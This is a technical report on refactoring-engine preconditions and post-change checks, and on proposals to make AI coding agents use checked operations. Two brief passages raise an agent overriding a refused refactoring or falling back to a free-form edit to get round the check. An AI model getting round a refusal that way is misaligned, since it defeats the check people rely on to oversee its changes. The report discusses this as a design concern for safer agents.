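# Refactoring preconditions as a model for checked actions by AI coding agents

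## What is a refactoring engine, and why compare it with a coding agent's tools?

Refactoring means changing the structure of a program without changing its observable behaviour. For example, programmers rename a misleadingly named function, move it to a file where it fits better, or split a long function into two shorter ones. These changes usually make the next feature or bug fix easier to write. Refactoring by hand is tedious and risky because a single name may occur in hundreds of places. Most programming environments therefore include a refactoring engine, the component that checks a requested refactoring and carries it out across the whole program.

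Coding agents now do much of this work. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop, reading files, calling tools and acting on the results. It usually changes a program through free-form edits, in which the model writes the replacement text itself and no tool checks what that text means. A refactoring engine instead carries out a named action only after checking that certain conditions hold. Would coding agents be safer if they worked that way too?

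### What has to stay the same

Martin Fowler, whose 1999 book made refactoring popular, defined it as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing the observable behavior" (quoted in van den Bos, 2008). A tool can't enforce that condition until "observable behavior" is defined precisely. *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (Opdyke, 1992) gives a definition that is testable, at least in principle. If the program is run once before the change and once after it, with the same inputs, the outputs must be the same. This definition doesn't cover speed, so a change that makes the program slower can still qualify as a refactoring.

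An engine cannot run a program on every possible input, so it relies on preconditions. A precondition is a condition that must hold before an operation goes ahead, and the tool refuses the operation if it fails. For a rename, one precondition is that the new name is legal in the programming language, and another is that it does not clash with a name already in use. A postcondition is a condition that must hold afterwards, for instance that every call that reached the function under its old name now reaches it under the new one. In Opdyke's approach, if the preconditions are the right ones and they hold, the program's behaviour stays the same, so nobody has to verify that separately after each change.

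### A rename, run by an engine

Here is a small billing program in Java-like code. A class describes a kind of object, and the functions inside it are its methods. A subclass inherits the methods of the class it extends, but can replace one by defining its own method with the same name and argument types.

```java
class Account {
    int balance;

    void charge(int amount) {
        balance = balance - amount;        // takes money
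    }
}

class TrialAccount extends Account {
    void record(int amount) {
        log("trial charge: " + amount);    // only logs
    }

    void renew() {
        charge(30);                        // inherited from Account
    }
}
```

When a trial customer with a balance of 100 renews, the balance drops to 70. Now suppose a programmer finds the name `record` too vague and renames the method to `charge`. The program still compiles, but `TrialAccount` now has its own `charge`, which replaces the inherited one. The call inside `renew` now reaches this method, even though the text of `renew` hasn't changed. When the customer renews, the program writes a line to the log and the balance stays at 100.

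Opdyke gives the same case in C++, with functions called F1, F2 and F3, to show why recompiling after each change can't replace checking first. The compiler detects violations of the language's rules, and this program has none.

With an engine, the programmer starts by placing the cursor on `record` and choosing Rename. The engine receives the cursor's position in the file, which identifies one declaration, the `record` method of `TrialAccount`, and excludes everything else in the program with the same name.

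The engine then resolves references by finding every place where the program uses that declaration. It parses the code and works out which declaration each occurrence of a name refers to. It therefore includes a call to `record` on a trial account, but not a `record` method in an unrelated audio class or the word "record" in an error message. Many editors leave this kind of analysis to a language server, a separate program that analyses code and handles requests from the editor. In the sample exchange in Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol*, the editor sends a file name, `use.cpp`, and a cursor position, and the server returns another file name, `provide.cpp`, and the character range of the definition. The protocol also has a request for renaming. According to the documentation of ls-types, a code library that defines the protocol's messages, the server must return an error if the new name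 is not valid.

Next, the engine checks the preconditions. Eclipse, a widely used environment for Java, does this in two rounds, as described in SciJava's *Class Refactoring*, a copy of the documentation for the template that Eclipse refactorings build on. The engine first checks conditions that depend only on what the programmer selected. It then takes the remaining input, here the new name, and checks everything that depends on that. It creates the change only after both rounds, and should not create one if either round ended in a fatal result. The rename to `charge` would pass the first round, since `record` can be renamed. In the second round, an engine with the right precondition would find that `TrialAccount` already inherits a `charge` and that `renew` calls it.

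The programmer can preview a refactoring before it changes any files. IntelliJ IDEA, the main commercial environment for Java, lists the places it will change and lets the user exclude some of them, according to JetBrains' *Code refactoring*. JetBrains recommends a preview particularly for classes and public methods, because renaming one could affect many files, as its *Rename refactorings* warns.

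Finally, the engine in theory either applies the change or refuses it, but actual products are more lenient. Eclipse's *Refactoring Wizard* grades problems as information, warnings, errors or stop problems. An error means that the refactoring is very likely to break compilation or change what the code does. Eclipse advises against continuing after an error but allows it. Only a stop problem blocks the change, as when a user tries to turn a selected comment into a method. IntelliJ IDEA shows a list of conflicts beside a button labelled "Refactor Anyway". So in everyday tools, a failed precondition is often a strong warning that a person can overrule.

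### Where the engines came from

The research goes back to two doctoral theses. Griswold (1991), in *Program Restructuring as an Aid to Software Maintenance*, argued that restructuring by hand is expensive and error-prone, and that a tool could preserve a program's meaning while engineers changed its structure. Griswold's prototype worked on programs in Scheme, a small language popular in teaching and research. According to the University of Washington's *An alternative approach*, the engineer made a local change and the tool made the compensating changes elsewhere; if it could not, the change did not go through. Opdyke's thesis, a year later at the University of Illinois, dealt with object-oriented C++ programs, which are built from classes like the two above. Opdyke studied two years of structural changes to one file-system framework and used them to define twenty-six low-level refactorings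 and three larger kinds composed from them.

*Practical Analysis for Refactoring* (Roberts, 1999) presents the design of the Refactoring Browser, a tool that commercial developers used for the Smalltalk language. It checked in a second or less whether an action was safe, and displayed a warning if it wasn't. Ralph Johnson, who supervised both Opdyke and Roberts, recalls in *Program Restructuring* that the team cared more about making the tool fast, safe and easy to use than about making it powerful. Even so, it took three or four years to become widely used. Companies then began selling similar tools for Java, and rename, move and extract method are now ordinary menu items in mainstream development environments.

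### The same rename, done by a coding agent

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code does the job quite differently. Anthropic distinguishes the model from the harness, the software that provides file access, runs commands and keeps the agent's loop running. The model cannot read or change a file directly. It issues a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the harness runs the tool and returns the result. In the loop Anthropic describes, the model reads the result and either issues another call or finishes.

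Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists tools including Grep, which searches files for a pattern, Edit, which makes targeted changes to a file, and Bash, which runs shell commands. An agent asked to rename `record` might search for `record(`, read the files that match, discard the irrelevant hits and send an edit for each remaining place. In the text editor tool that Anthropic documents for developers, a replacement request contains the old and new text, and software swaps one for the other. The agent would then compile the program and run whatever tests exist, and both steps would succeed if no test renews a trial account.

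A text-based rename can go wrong in two ways. The agent may miss a use of the old name, which is the reason JetBrains gives for calling manual renaming unsafe. In Java, the compiler will normally report the leftover call. The new name may also collide with an existing one and redirect a call, as in `renew`. This is much more worrying because there is no error message.

Edit has its own preconditions. According to the documentation of ExAthena, an independent library that copies the tool's behaviour, the old text must occur in the file, and only once unless the agent has asked to replace every occurrence. This is a sensible guard against changing the wrong line. But because the rule only checks text, replacing `void record` with `void charge` satisfies it and can still change which method a call reaches.

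Claude Code can also query language servers for definitions, references and type errors. This would help the agent find all the callers of `record`, but the server would report no type errors, because the renamed program has none. Permission prompts instead control whether the agent may use a tool at all, and on several of Anthropic's subscription plans a classifier now answers most of them by default.

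A capable model may still read `Account` first, detect the clash and suggest another name, but that depends on the model, the instructions and which files it happened to open. A refactoring engine with the relevant precondition checks for the clash on every request.

### The proposal

This report examines a proposal in which the agent chooses which operation to request and a deterministic tool determines whether it may happen. A deterministic tool always gives the same answer to the same request on the same program. The agent would send a request such as `rename(TrialAccount.record, "charge")` instead of replacement text. The tool would either complete the change or refuse it and give a reason, such as that the new method would replace the `charge` that `renew` calls. A checked operation is a named action that a tool carries out only if its preconditions hold.

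Programmers and engines have divided the work this way from the beginning. Opdyke held that a tool can make sure each refactoring is applied correctly but cannot decide which ones to apply, because a good design depends on the application and the designer. Opdyke added that safe refactorings chosen at random are more likely to spoil a design than to improve it. Under the proposal, the agent chooses the refactorings instead of the programmer, and the engine still checks only whether they preserve the program's behaviour.

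The "Refactor Anyway" button is harder to carry over to a coding agent's tools. A programmer who presses it has at least had the chance to read the list of conflicts and may know something the engine's checks don't cover. If an agent can press it, or can make a free-form edit after a refusal, the precondition is only advisory. For the precondition to be binding, only a person can be allowed to override a refusal.

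The proposal's appeal depends on three independent claims. The first is that the checks work, meaning that a program behaves as before after any refactoring the engine allows. Because this claim is only about engines, researchers can test it without a language model.

Another claim is that the checks help agents. Even a flawless engine would add little if agents already avoided the mistakes it catches or seldom called it. To settle this, researchers need to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without checked operations.

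A refactoring engine's checks don't cover everything that coding agents do. Suppose the next request is to give trial customers a discount on renewal. `renew` should now charge them a different amount, so a test for unchanged behaviour would reject the correct change. Or suppose the agent uses Bash to delete old accounts from the live database. No source code changes, so a refactoring engine has nothing to check.

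## How do preconditions keep a program's behaviour unchanged?

A refactoring engine can allow a refactoring only if it preserves the program's behaviour on every possible run, and the engine has to check this without running the program. Opdyke made this manageable by defining unchanged behaviour narrowly and listing the ways restructuring tends to break it. Each refactoring has preconditions that rule out these problems.

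### What counts as the same behaviour

Opdyke applies the rule of same inputs, same outputs to `main`, the function where a program starts, and treats it as the program's only contact with the outside world. Two versions that satisfy the rule are equivalent. With P for the program before the refactoring and P′ for the program after it:

```
P ≡ P′   means   for every input x:  output(P, x) = output(P′, x)
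```

A refactoring may change anything in the code it touches, as long as the rest of the program gets the same results as before, including side effects, when it calls that code. Renaming a widely used variable touches most of the program, while replacing one function call with the function's body touches only a small part.

Opdyke considered a stricter rule that would be easier to check. Every reference would have to lead to the same variable or function, in the same class, as before. He rejected it because it would forbid many useful changes, such as moving a variable from a subclass up to its superclass. His scheme does not cover programs that depend on how objects are laid out in memory. If a C++ program does arithmetic on a variable's address, for example, moving the variable may change the result.

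The definition was still in use in 2021, when *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues) started from it and reviewed 28 studies of how to keep behaviour unchanged.

### Seven properties that refactoring easily breaks

While building a prototype, Opdyke found seven properties that a program easily loses unless the tool explicitly checks for them. The table pairs each with a change to the billing program that would violate it.

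| Property after the refactoring | A change that violates it | Does the Java compiler object? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A class has at most one direct superclass, which is not also one of its subclasses | Make `Account` extend `TrialAccount` | Yes |
| 2. Classes have distinct names | Rename `TrialAccount` to `Account` | Yes |
| 3. Members of a class have distinct names | Add a second variable `balance` to `Account` | Yes |
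| 4. No subclass redefines an inherited variable | Add a variable `balance` to `TrialAccount` | No |
| 5. A method that replaces an inherited one has a compatible signature | Give `TrialAccount` a `charge(int)` that returns a number | Yes |
| 6. Every assignment is type-safe | Store a plain `Account` in a `TrialAccount` variable | Yes |
| 7. References and operations are semantically equivalent to those before | Rename `record` to `charge` | No |

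According to Opdyke, recompiling could reveal violations of the first six properties but might miss the seventh. In Java, the compiler also accepts a violation of property 4, because a subclass may legally declare its own `balance`, which hides the inherited one. In *Specifying and Implementing Refactorings*, Schäfer and de Moor (2010) describe how turning a local variable into a field can hide an inherited field of the same name, so that existing references silently refer to the new one.

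Property 7 restates the definition of equivalence, so an engine can't check it by comparing names, types and superclasses, as it can the other six. Most of the difficulty in writing a precondition comes from finding a checkable condition that guarantees property 7.

The list came from experience with a prototype, so it is not guaranteed to be complete. Ó Cinnéide (2000), in *Automated Application of Design Patterns*, reports that later researchers found at least three more necessary properties. Opdyke also worked with a simplified C++, in which a class could have only one direct superclass and no two methods with the same name.

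### The rename, clause by clause

Renaming `TrialAccount.record` to `charge`, which stops renewals from taking money, violates only property 7.

Opdyke's precondition for renaming a method catches this. Let F be the method, C its class and n the new name. Let own(C) be the methods C defines, inherited(C) the methods it inherits, and below(C) all its direct and indirect subclasses. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ⇒ means "implies" and ∨ means "or".

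```
(1)  ∀ M in own(C):         name(M) ≠ n
(2)  if F is not private,
     ∀ S in below(C), ∀ M in own(S):   name(M) ≠ n
(3)  ∀ G in inherited(C):   name(G) = n  ⇒  signature(G) matches signature(F)
(4)  ∀ G in inherited(C):   name(G) = n  ⇒  unused(G, C) ∨ equivalent(F, G)
```

unused(G, C) means that no code calls G on an object of class C or of any class below it, and equivalent(F, G) means that the two methods do the same thing. The thesis has a fifth clause that largely repeats clauses 3 and 4. Clauses 3 to 5 of the thesis version also use F's current name where Opdyke evidently meant the new one, so the formula above uses the new name.

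For the billing program, F is `record`, C is `TrialAccount` and n is `charge`. Clause 1 holds because `TrialAccount` defines only `record` and `renew`. Clause 2 holds because `TrialAccount` has no subclasses. Clause 3 holds because the `charge` method that `TrialAccount` inherits takes an `int` and returns nothing, as `record` does. Because the signatures match, Java accepts the renamed method as a valid override of the inherited one and doesn't report the mistake.

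Clause 4 fails because the inherited `charge` is neither unused nor equivalent to `record`. `renew` calls `charge` on a trial account, and `charge` reduces the balance, while `record` only writes to the log. An engine with this precondition therefore refuses the rename before changing any file.

Clause 3 shows that a precondition is specific to a programming language. Suppose `record` took text instead of a number. Java would treat `charge(String)` and `charge(int)` as separate methods, so the call `charge(30)` would still take the money and the rename would be harmless. Clause 3 would block it anyway, because the signatures differ. The clause is therefore overly strong, meaning that it blocks a harmless change. An overly weak precondition allows a change that breaks the program or alters its behaviour.

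### From one step to many

Most restructuring takes more than one step. Equivalence is transitive: if P₀ ≡ P₁ and P₁ ≡ P₂, then P₀ ≡ P₂, because all three programs give the same output for each input. A sequence of any length therefore preserves behaviour if every step does. However, each step's precondition must hold for the program as it stands when that step begins, which may differ from the original program.

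Suppose the programmer still wants `record` to have the name `charge`. One solution is to rename `Account.charge` to `debit` first. No other method has that name, so the engine allows the change and updates the call in `renew`. `TrialAccount` no longer inherits anything called `charge`, so clause 4 now holds and the second rename can go ahead:

```java
class TrialAccount extends Account {
    void charge(int amount) {              // formerly record
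        log("trial charge: " + amount);
    }

    void renew() {
        debit(30);                         // formerly charge(30)
    }
}
```

The names may be questionable, but a renewal still deducts 30 from the balance. If the steps were run in the opposite order, the engine would reject the first one.

Opdyke built larger refactorings in the same way. One of them hides a variable by creating functions that read and set it, then replacing every direct use of the variable with a call to one of them. The replacement step requires the functions to exist. The original program lacks them, but the creation step adds them, so the whole operation requires only that their names are not already in use.

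With preconditions alone, a tool has to carry out one step before it can check the next. *Specification, Implementation and Verification of Refactorings* (Schäfer, 2010) explains that Roberts removed this limit by giving refactorings postconditions as well. If an earlier step's postcondition guarantees something a later step needs, the tool doesn't have to check it again.

In the billing program, the postcondition of the `debit` rename is that the method formerly called `charge` now has the name `debit`. The tool substitutes this into clause 4 of the next rename. The test "name(G) = charge" becomes "debit = charge", which is false, so the implication holds. The tool has established this without editing anything. Ó Cinnéide gives the general rule for two refactorings R₁ and R₂:

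```
pre(R₁ then R₂)  =  pre(R₁)  and  [ pre(R₂), evaluated with post(R₁) applied ]
```

For a longer sequence, the tool treats the first two steps as one and repeats the calculation, which takes n − 1 rounds for n steps.

Ó Cinnéide shows that checking all the preconditions at the start of a sequence can reject sequences that work and accept ones that don't. For example, a sequence might create a class and then add a method to it. Creating the class requires that it doesn't exist yet, while adding the method requires that it does, so the combined conditions contradict each other even though the sequence works. If a sequence instead deletes a class and then adds a method to it, the combined condition is only that the class exists, so the check can pass even though the sequence can never work.

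Ó Cinnéide argues that checking a sequence of refactorings in advance is never slower than trying the steps one at a time and rolling back if one fails, and is much faster when the sequence turns out to be impossible. Some refactorings also can't be undone, so rolling back would require the tool to save copies of the program. Version control has made copies easy to save, but advance checking would still suit a coding agent. The agent could submit a plan of ten refactorings and learn that the seventh is impossible before the tool changed any files.

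This method can handle fairly elaborate changes. Ó Cinnéide extended it to steps that repeat over a set of methods or classes, and built a prototype that introduces seven standard design patterns into Java programs. The calculations took considerable effort and sometimes relied on informal knowledge of Java, so Ó Cinnéide avoids calling them proofs. Roberts's own version gives a weaker guarantee. According to Ó Cinnéide, Roberts assumed that a sequence was legal instead of testing this, and allowed individual steps to change behaviour. Anquetil, Campero and colleagues studied the version of Roberts's refactorings that survives in Pharo, a modern relative of Smalltalk, and they believe composition has received little attention since Roberts's work.

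### Conditions that no tool can always decide

One part of clause 4 is much harder to check than it looks. Suppose that `renew` didn't call `charge`, but that another part of the billing program contained this method:

```java
void settle(Account a) {
    a.charge(30);
}
```

Java selects which `charge` to run when the program reaches the call, based on what kind of object `a` is. If `a` is ever a trial account, renaming `record` to `charge` will change what `settle` does. To evaluate unused(G, C) exactly, the engine would have to identify every object that could ever reach that call.

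No tool can decide for every program whether the inherited `charge` is unused. If a program passes a trial account to `settle` only after some long search has finished, the engine must decide whether the search ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program. The condition is therefore undecidable, as is whether two methods are equivalent.

Opdyke found that most refactorings have preconditions that are easy to check, and only a few run into this problem. For those few, an engine has to use a conservative approximation, a simpler test that never accepts an unsafe change but refuses some safe ones. For example, when a refactoring replaces code with a call to an equivalent function, Opdyke's test counts the two as equivalent if they have the same syntactic structure apart from variable names. The test therefore treats `x + x` and `2 * x`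 as different.

Splitting a class needs a more elaborate approximation. Suppose the billing program had only one class, `Account`, with a variable `kind` that was either `TRIAL` or `FULL`, and that `charge` tested `kind` to decide what to do. One of Opdyke's larger refactorings would replace the test with two subclasses. This is safe only if an account's `kind` never changes, because a Java or C++ object cannot change class.

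To check this, the engine uses data flow analysis, which traces where each variable gets its values. The analysis treats every path through the code as possible. If a function's effects are unknown, the analysis has to treat the function as changing every variable it can reach. When the analysis finds no assignment that could change `kind`, the split is safe. But a single `kind = FULL` in a branch that never runs makes the engine refuse the split. Better analysis would reduce such refusals, but Opdyke points out that any solution will still reject some valid refactorings.

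A tool can also ask the programmer whether a precondition holds. Ó Cinnéide considers this reasonable, since a programmer refactoring by hand would have to make the same judgement. It's less reassuring with a coding agent, because the question would go to the model whose mistakes the check is meant to catch.

Other tools get the missing information by running the program. In Smalltalk, an engine cannot find all the callers of a method from the text alone. The Refactoring Browser therefore ran the program's tests and recorded which methods made the calls, as Ó Cinnéide describes, so it could miss callers that the tests didn't exercise. *Making Software Refactorings Safer* (Eilertsen, 2016) added run-time checks to two Java refactorings to supplement the simpler conditions that Eclipse tests beforehand. These checks work in combination with unit tests and can reveal a problem only after the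 engine has changed the code.

### Changing the code first and checking afterwards

Max Schäfer and colleagues at Oxford proposed a different design. Their engine records the relationships in a program that affect its behaviour, makes the change, and then checks whether any of them have changed. If one has, the engine repairs it or abandons the refactoring.

They mainly object that somebody has to work out preconditions by hand from the rules of the language. Java's rules for names are intricate, as Schäfer shows, and change over time. Java 5 let programs import a constant such as `Math.PI` and refer to it as `PI`. From then on, renaming a variable to `PI` could redirect references that had been safe before, and several commercial-grade engines failed to detect this. Each refactoring also has its own preconditions, so a check that protects one may be missing from another. Eclipse prevented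 a renamed parameter from capturing references to a field, but did not prevent a newly added parameter from doing the same.

To rename something, Schäfer's engine works in three steps:

1. It finds every name that the change could affect and records which declaration each one refers to.
2. It changes the name.
3. It looks up the recorded names again. If one now leads to a different declaration, the engine tries to write the reference in another way that reaches the original. If there is no such way, it gives up and leaves the program as it was.

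The third step depends on two functions. At a position p in the program, lookup takes a reference and gives the declaration it leads to. Access does the reverse, taking a declaration d and constructing a reference to it. The engine needs them to satisfy

```
lookupₚ(accessₚ(d)) = d     whenever accessₚ(d) exists
```

A reference that the engine constructs must resolve to the intended declaration. The engine's developers can derive each rule for constructing references from the corresponding rule for looking up names. When the language gains a feature that affects names, they can see from the new lookup rule what they have to add.

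Suppose a programmer wants to rename the parameter `amount` in `Account.charge` to `balance`. Replacing the name alone would turn the body into `balance = balance - balance`. All three names would then refer to the parameter, and the account's balance would never change. Opdyke's precondition refuses this rename because the class already has a variable called `balance`. Schäfer's engine would notice that two references no longer lead to the field and repair them:

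```java
this.balance = this.balance - balance;
```

Schäfer's engine cannot repair the rename from `record` to `charge`. The engine also records which methods override which. `record` overrides nothing, but under its new name it would override `Account.charge`. Rewriting a reference doesn't remove that override, so the engine abandons the change. Both designs therefore stop the mistake in the billing program.

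Names aren't enough when a refactoring moves data around. Schäfer and de Moor show this with a function that multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n. An equivalent version is:

```java
int product(int n) {
    if (n < 2) {
        return 1;
    }
    int saved = n;
    return product(n - 1) * saved;
}
```

`product(4)` returns 24 when `saved` is a local variable. If a refactoring turns `saved` into a field, all calls share it. The inner calls then overwrite `saved` before the outer ones use it, and `product(4)` returns 8. A check on names would not detect this change, because every name still refers to the right variable.

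Their engine therefore also records, for each use of a variable, which assignments could have supplied its value. Before the change, `saved` in the last line can only get its value from the assignment just above it. Afterwards, it could also get a value from an assignment made during the recursive call, so the engine detects a difference and rejects the change.

If the last line were `return saved * product(n - 1)`, Java would read `saved` before making the recursive call, and the refactoring would be harmless. The recorded assignments would stay the same, so the engine would allow it. A simple precondition banning this refactoring in recursive functions would block both versions. Schäfer and de Moor add that it is undecidable in general whether a method is recursive, since Java may not determine which method a call reaches until run time.

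The same approach extends to programs that do several things at once, where the same input can give different outputs depending on timing. Opdyke's definition doesn't allow for this. Schäfer and de Moor track the order in which parts of the program may use shared data and require a refactoring to preserve it.

Checking a refactoring afterwards does not avoid undecidability. The engine still has to estimate which assignments could reach a variable, and Schäfer acknowledges that precise results may be impossible for calls into code that the engine cannot analyse. This engine too will therefore refuse some harmless changes.

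Schäfer compared the two designs on Eclipse's own 732 tests for renaming. The new engine gave the same result as Eclipse in 452 tests. In another 116, it completed a rename that Eclipse is supposed to refuse, often by adding a qualifier such as `this`. It lacked a minor feature needed for 75 tests, and the remaining 89 didn't apply, mostly because the program in the test didn't compile. This is good evidence that Eclipse's preconditions were stronger than they needed to be. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Eclipse's developers chose the tests and could only include problems they had thought of. The new engine was also fast enough, taking between 1.4 and 3.3 seconds for each of thirteen trial renames once it had loaded a web server of about 100,000 lines.

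Preconditions still have some advantages. Schäfer and de Moor themselves recommend them for shallow conditions that must hold for a refactoring to make sense at all. Opdyke's rename is also more permissive than theirs in one respect. If no code calls `charge` on a trial account, clause 4 allows renaming `record` to `charge`, whereas Schäfer's engine rejects any rename that changes which methods override which. Because preconditions describe the program before the change, a tool can also combine them with postconditions to check a whole plan in advance.

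Schäfer calls the difference between the two designs an implementation detail, up to a point, because a condition on the changed program can often be rewritten as a condition on the original. A coding agent wouldn't need to know which design it was using, since both either complete a request or refuse it.

### What has a machine proved?

Opdyke argued informally, one refactoring at a time, that the preconditions were sufficient to preserve behaviour. A stronger approach is to define mathematically what programs in a language do and then prove that a refactoring preserves it. Several researchers had done this for particular refactorings by 2010, but according to Schäfer they had always used toy languages or simplified versions of real ones. Of the 28 studies on behaviour preservation that AlOmar and colleagues reviewed, 27 had only academic authors, and some types of refactoring had received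 little study.

Schäfer used Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that when `access` constructs a reference to a declaration, looking up that reference leads back to the same declaration. The repair step depends on this property, and the proof applies to every program in the language it covers.

That language is a small core of Java, so the result relies on the core reproducing Java's naming rules faithfully. The theorem itself shows only that every name still refers to the same declaration. Concluding that the program behaves as before takes a further argument, which Schäfer gives in detail for renaming but does not check by machine. The engine that refactors full Java 5 programs follows the same design as the version in Coq but is separate software, so a bug in it could break a program without contradicting the proof.

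## When does a refactoring that passes its checks still break something?

A refactoring can pass every check and still break something for two reasons. The engine may be faulty because its developers left out a precondition, wrote one incorrectly or made a mistake in the code that performs the change. Or the engine may work as intended, but something outside the code it analysed, such as a configuration file on another team's server, depends on what it changed. Engines make a closed-world assumption that the code they analyse includes everything that depends on the change. Testing an engine can find faults in it, but doesn't give it access to those outside dependencies.

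### Testing engines on thousands of small programs

To test a refactoring engine, researchers need many programs to refactor and a way to tell whether each one still behaves as before. Soares, Gheyi and Massoni used a generator that produces every Java program within a chosen size limit in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*. They tested 29 refactorings from Eclipse, NetBeans and JRRT, a research engine that grew out of Schäfer's work. In 153,444 transformations, they found 57 bugs that cause compilation errors and 63 that change behaviour.

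There were too many results to inspect by hand, so the researchers judged them with a tool called SafeRefactor. *Detecting Overly Strong Preconditions in Refactoring Engines*, by Mongiovi, Gheyi and colleagues, describes how it works. SafeRefactor finds the methods that a change could affect, including those that call an affected method. It selects the public ones whose signature did not change, generates random tests for them, and runs the same tests on both versions of the program. If any result differs, the refactoring has changed the program's behaviour.

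Suppose the methods in the billing program were public and `Account` had a `getBalance` method. A generated test might create a trial account, call `renew` and read the balance, which would be −30 in the original program but 0 if a faulty engine had renamed `record` to `charge`.

If SafeRefactor's tests give the same results before and after a refactoring, that shows only that they found no difference. *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Engine Bugs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an Eclipse bug that SafeRefactor misses. Eclipse's Make Static refactoring turns a method that belongs to an object into one that receives the object as an argument. In the bug report, the method contained an anonymous class that called `toCall` on itself, and Eclipse redirected this call to the object in the new argument. The program printed "Counter: 15" before the refactoring and "Counter: 5" afterwards,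 and Eclipse gave no warning. Make Static changes the method's signature, so SafeRefactor generates no tests for that method.

Wang and colleagues studied 518 bugs that the developers of Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans had fixed. The most common symptom was code that no longer compiled (242 bugs), followed by crashes (106) and changed behaviour (66). The default settings were enough to trigger 97.1% of the bugs. The team also used the reports of these bugs to look for similar mistakes in current versions and found 130 new bugs. They submitted 21 of these, and developers had confirmed ten by the time of publication.

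Of the bugs studied, 165 came from incorrect transformations and only 62 from incorrect precondition checks. An engine can correctly allow a refactoring and then write the wrong code. Kim, Batory and Gligoric found both problems when they compared how four Java environments move a method to another class (*Code Transformation Issues in Move-Instance-Method Refactorings*). Of 20 relevant preconditions, Eclipse checked 18, Oracle's JDeveloper 11, IntelliJ IDEA 9 and NetBeans 8. The comparison somewhat favours Eclipse because they compiled the list largely from Eclipse's source code and error messages.

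All four could change behaviour regardless of what they checked. For example, moving method `m` from class `A` to class `B` turns the call `new A().m(new B())` into `new B().m(new A())`. Java evaluates the object before the dot first, so the program now creates the two objects in the opposite order. This is harmless unless creating them has side effects, such as taking the next free invoice number. Kim and colleagues had reported 25 bugs in Eclipse's version of this refactoring since 2012, and Eclipse's developers had fixed six.

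Language models have recently made it easier to find such bugs. Wang, Xu and Tan (2025), in *Testing Refactoring Engine via Historical Bug Report driven LLM*, had a model write variations on programs from old bug reports, and found 18 new bugs in the latest versions of Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA. They also cite a study in which existing test generators, including the one inside SafeRefactor, missed more than half of known engine bugs. Dong, Jiang and colleagues, in *Cross-Refactoring-Type Test Program Migration for Refactoring Engines*, had a model adapt a bug report about one refactoring into tests for others. An engine that overlooks a name clash in one refactoring may well overlook it in another. The tests exposed 85 previously unknown bugs in engines for Java, C/C++ and Python, 30 of which vendors have confirmed.

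Shared components could prevent some of these repeated mistakes. *Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)* (2025) develops one called locked references, based on Schäfer's method of keeping names tied to their declarations. If every refactoring used this component, developers would have to get name handling right only once. It would not prevent mistakes about execution order.

### An argument that Java evaluates too early

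IntelliJ IDEA made a mistake of that kind in Extract Method, which moves a piece of code into a method of its own. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, use it as an example. In simplified form, the original program is:

```java
void m() {
    Object[] x = {};           // an empty array
    boolean c = false;
    if (c) {
        print(x[0]);           // never runs
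    } else {
        print("ok");
    }
}
```

The condition `c` protects `x[0]`, which asks for the first element of an array that has none. Because `c` is false, the program skips that line and prints "ok". Now a programmer selects the `if` statement and extracts it into a new method `g`, with an option called "Fold parameters" switched on. With this option, the engine passes the value `x[0]` to the new method instead of the whole array:

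```java
void m() {
    Object[] x = {};
    boolean c = false;
    g(c, x[0]);                // fails here
}

void g(boolean c, Object y) {
    if (c) {
        print(y);
    } else {
        print("ok");
    }
}
```

Java evaluates all the arguments of a call before it enters the method, so it reads `x[0]` before `g` can test `c`, and the program stops with an error. The new code compiles, all the names still refer to the right things, and a test with a non-empty array would pass.

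The engine could have avoided this by passing `x` and keeping `x[0]` after the condition. Alternatively, a precondition could let the engine move an expression ahead of a condition only if evaluating it can't fail or have side effects. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the initial bug report.

### Checks that refuse harmless changes

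Adding preconditions can make a refactoring engine safer, but it can also make the engine reject useful refactorings. To find overly strong preconditions, Mongiovi and colleagues generated 154,040 small programs and tried ten refactorings in Eclipse and ten in JRRT. Whenever an engine rejected a refactoring, they disabled the precondition behind the error message and tried again. If the refactoring then went through and SafeRefactor detected no change in behaviour, they counted the precondition as overly strong.

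Of the 49 preconditions assessed this way, 30 were overly strong, 15 in each engine. Repeating the experiment with programs from the engines' own test suites turned up 14 in Eclipse and 4 in JRRT. These programs came from tests in which the developers had recorded a refusal as the correct result. A few of the findings were false alarms, because SafeRefactor ignores some differences that the developers care about.

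One JRRT check blocks a method move that would change which methods override which. Like Schäfer's rule for renaming, the check prevents real mistakes, but it also blocks the move when no code calls the method. In Eclipse, a method could not move to a class that already had a method of the same name, even when Java could distinguish the two by their argument types.

A check was counted among the 30 out of 49 if it refused even one harmless program, so the figure doesn't mean that most refusals are wrong. Wrong refusals are still a problem, though. Mongiovi and colleagues cite research in which programmers preferred an engine that goes ahead, even if they had to repair the result by hand. A coding agent might respond to a wrong refusal with a free-form edit.

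### How often does an applied refactoring fail?

A bug count is a poor guide to the share of refactorings that fail in practice, because one bug might cause a thousand failures or none. Bug counts from generated programs are even less useful for estimating this share, because researchers design those programs to reach unusual combinations. In the experiment by Mongiovi and colleagues, no program had more than three classes and three methods.

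Gligoric, Behrang and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic testing of refactoring engines on real software projects*, give a better estimate. They applied Eclipse's refactorings at many places in well-known open-source projects and found 77 new bugs in the Java engine and 43 in the C engine. Yet only 1.4% of the Java refactorings and 7.5% of the C refactorings failed, meaning that the engine reported a failure or the project no longer compiled. Neither percentage includes silent changes in behaviour.

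Even a low rate adds up. If each refactoring fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n refactorings is

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

If each refactoring has a 1.4% chance of failing, an agent that makes 50 of them has about an even chance of at least one failure. A compiler would report most failures of this kind, and the agent could then undo the refactoring.

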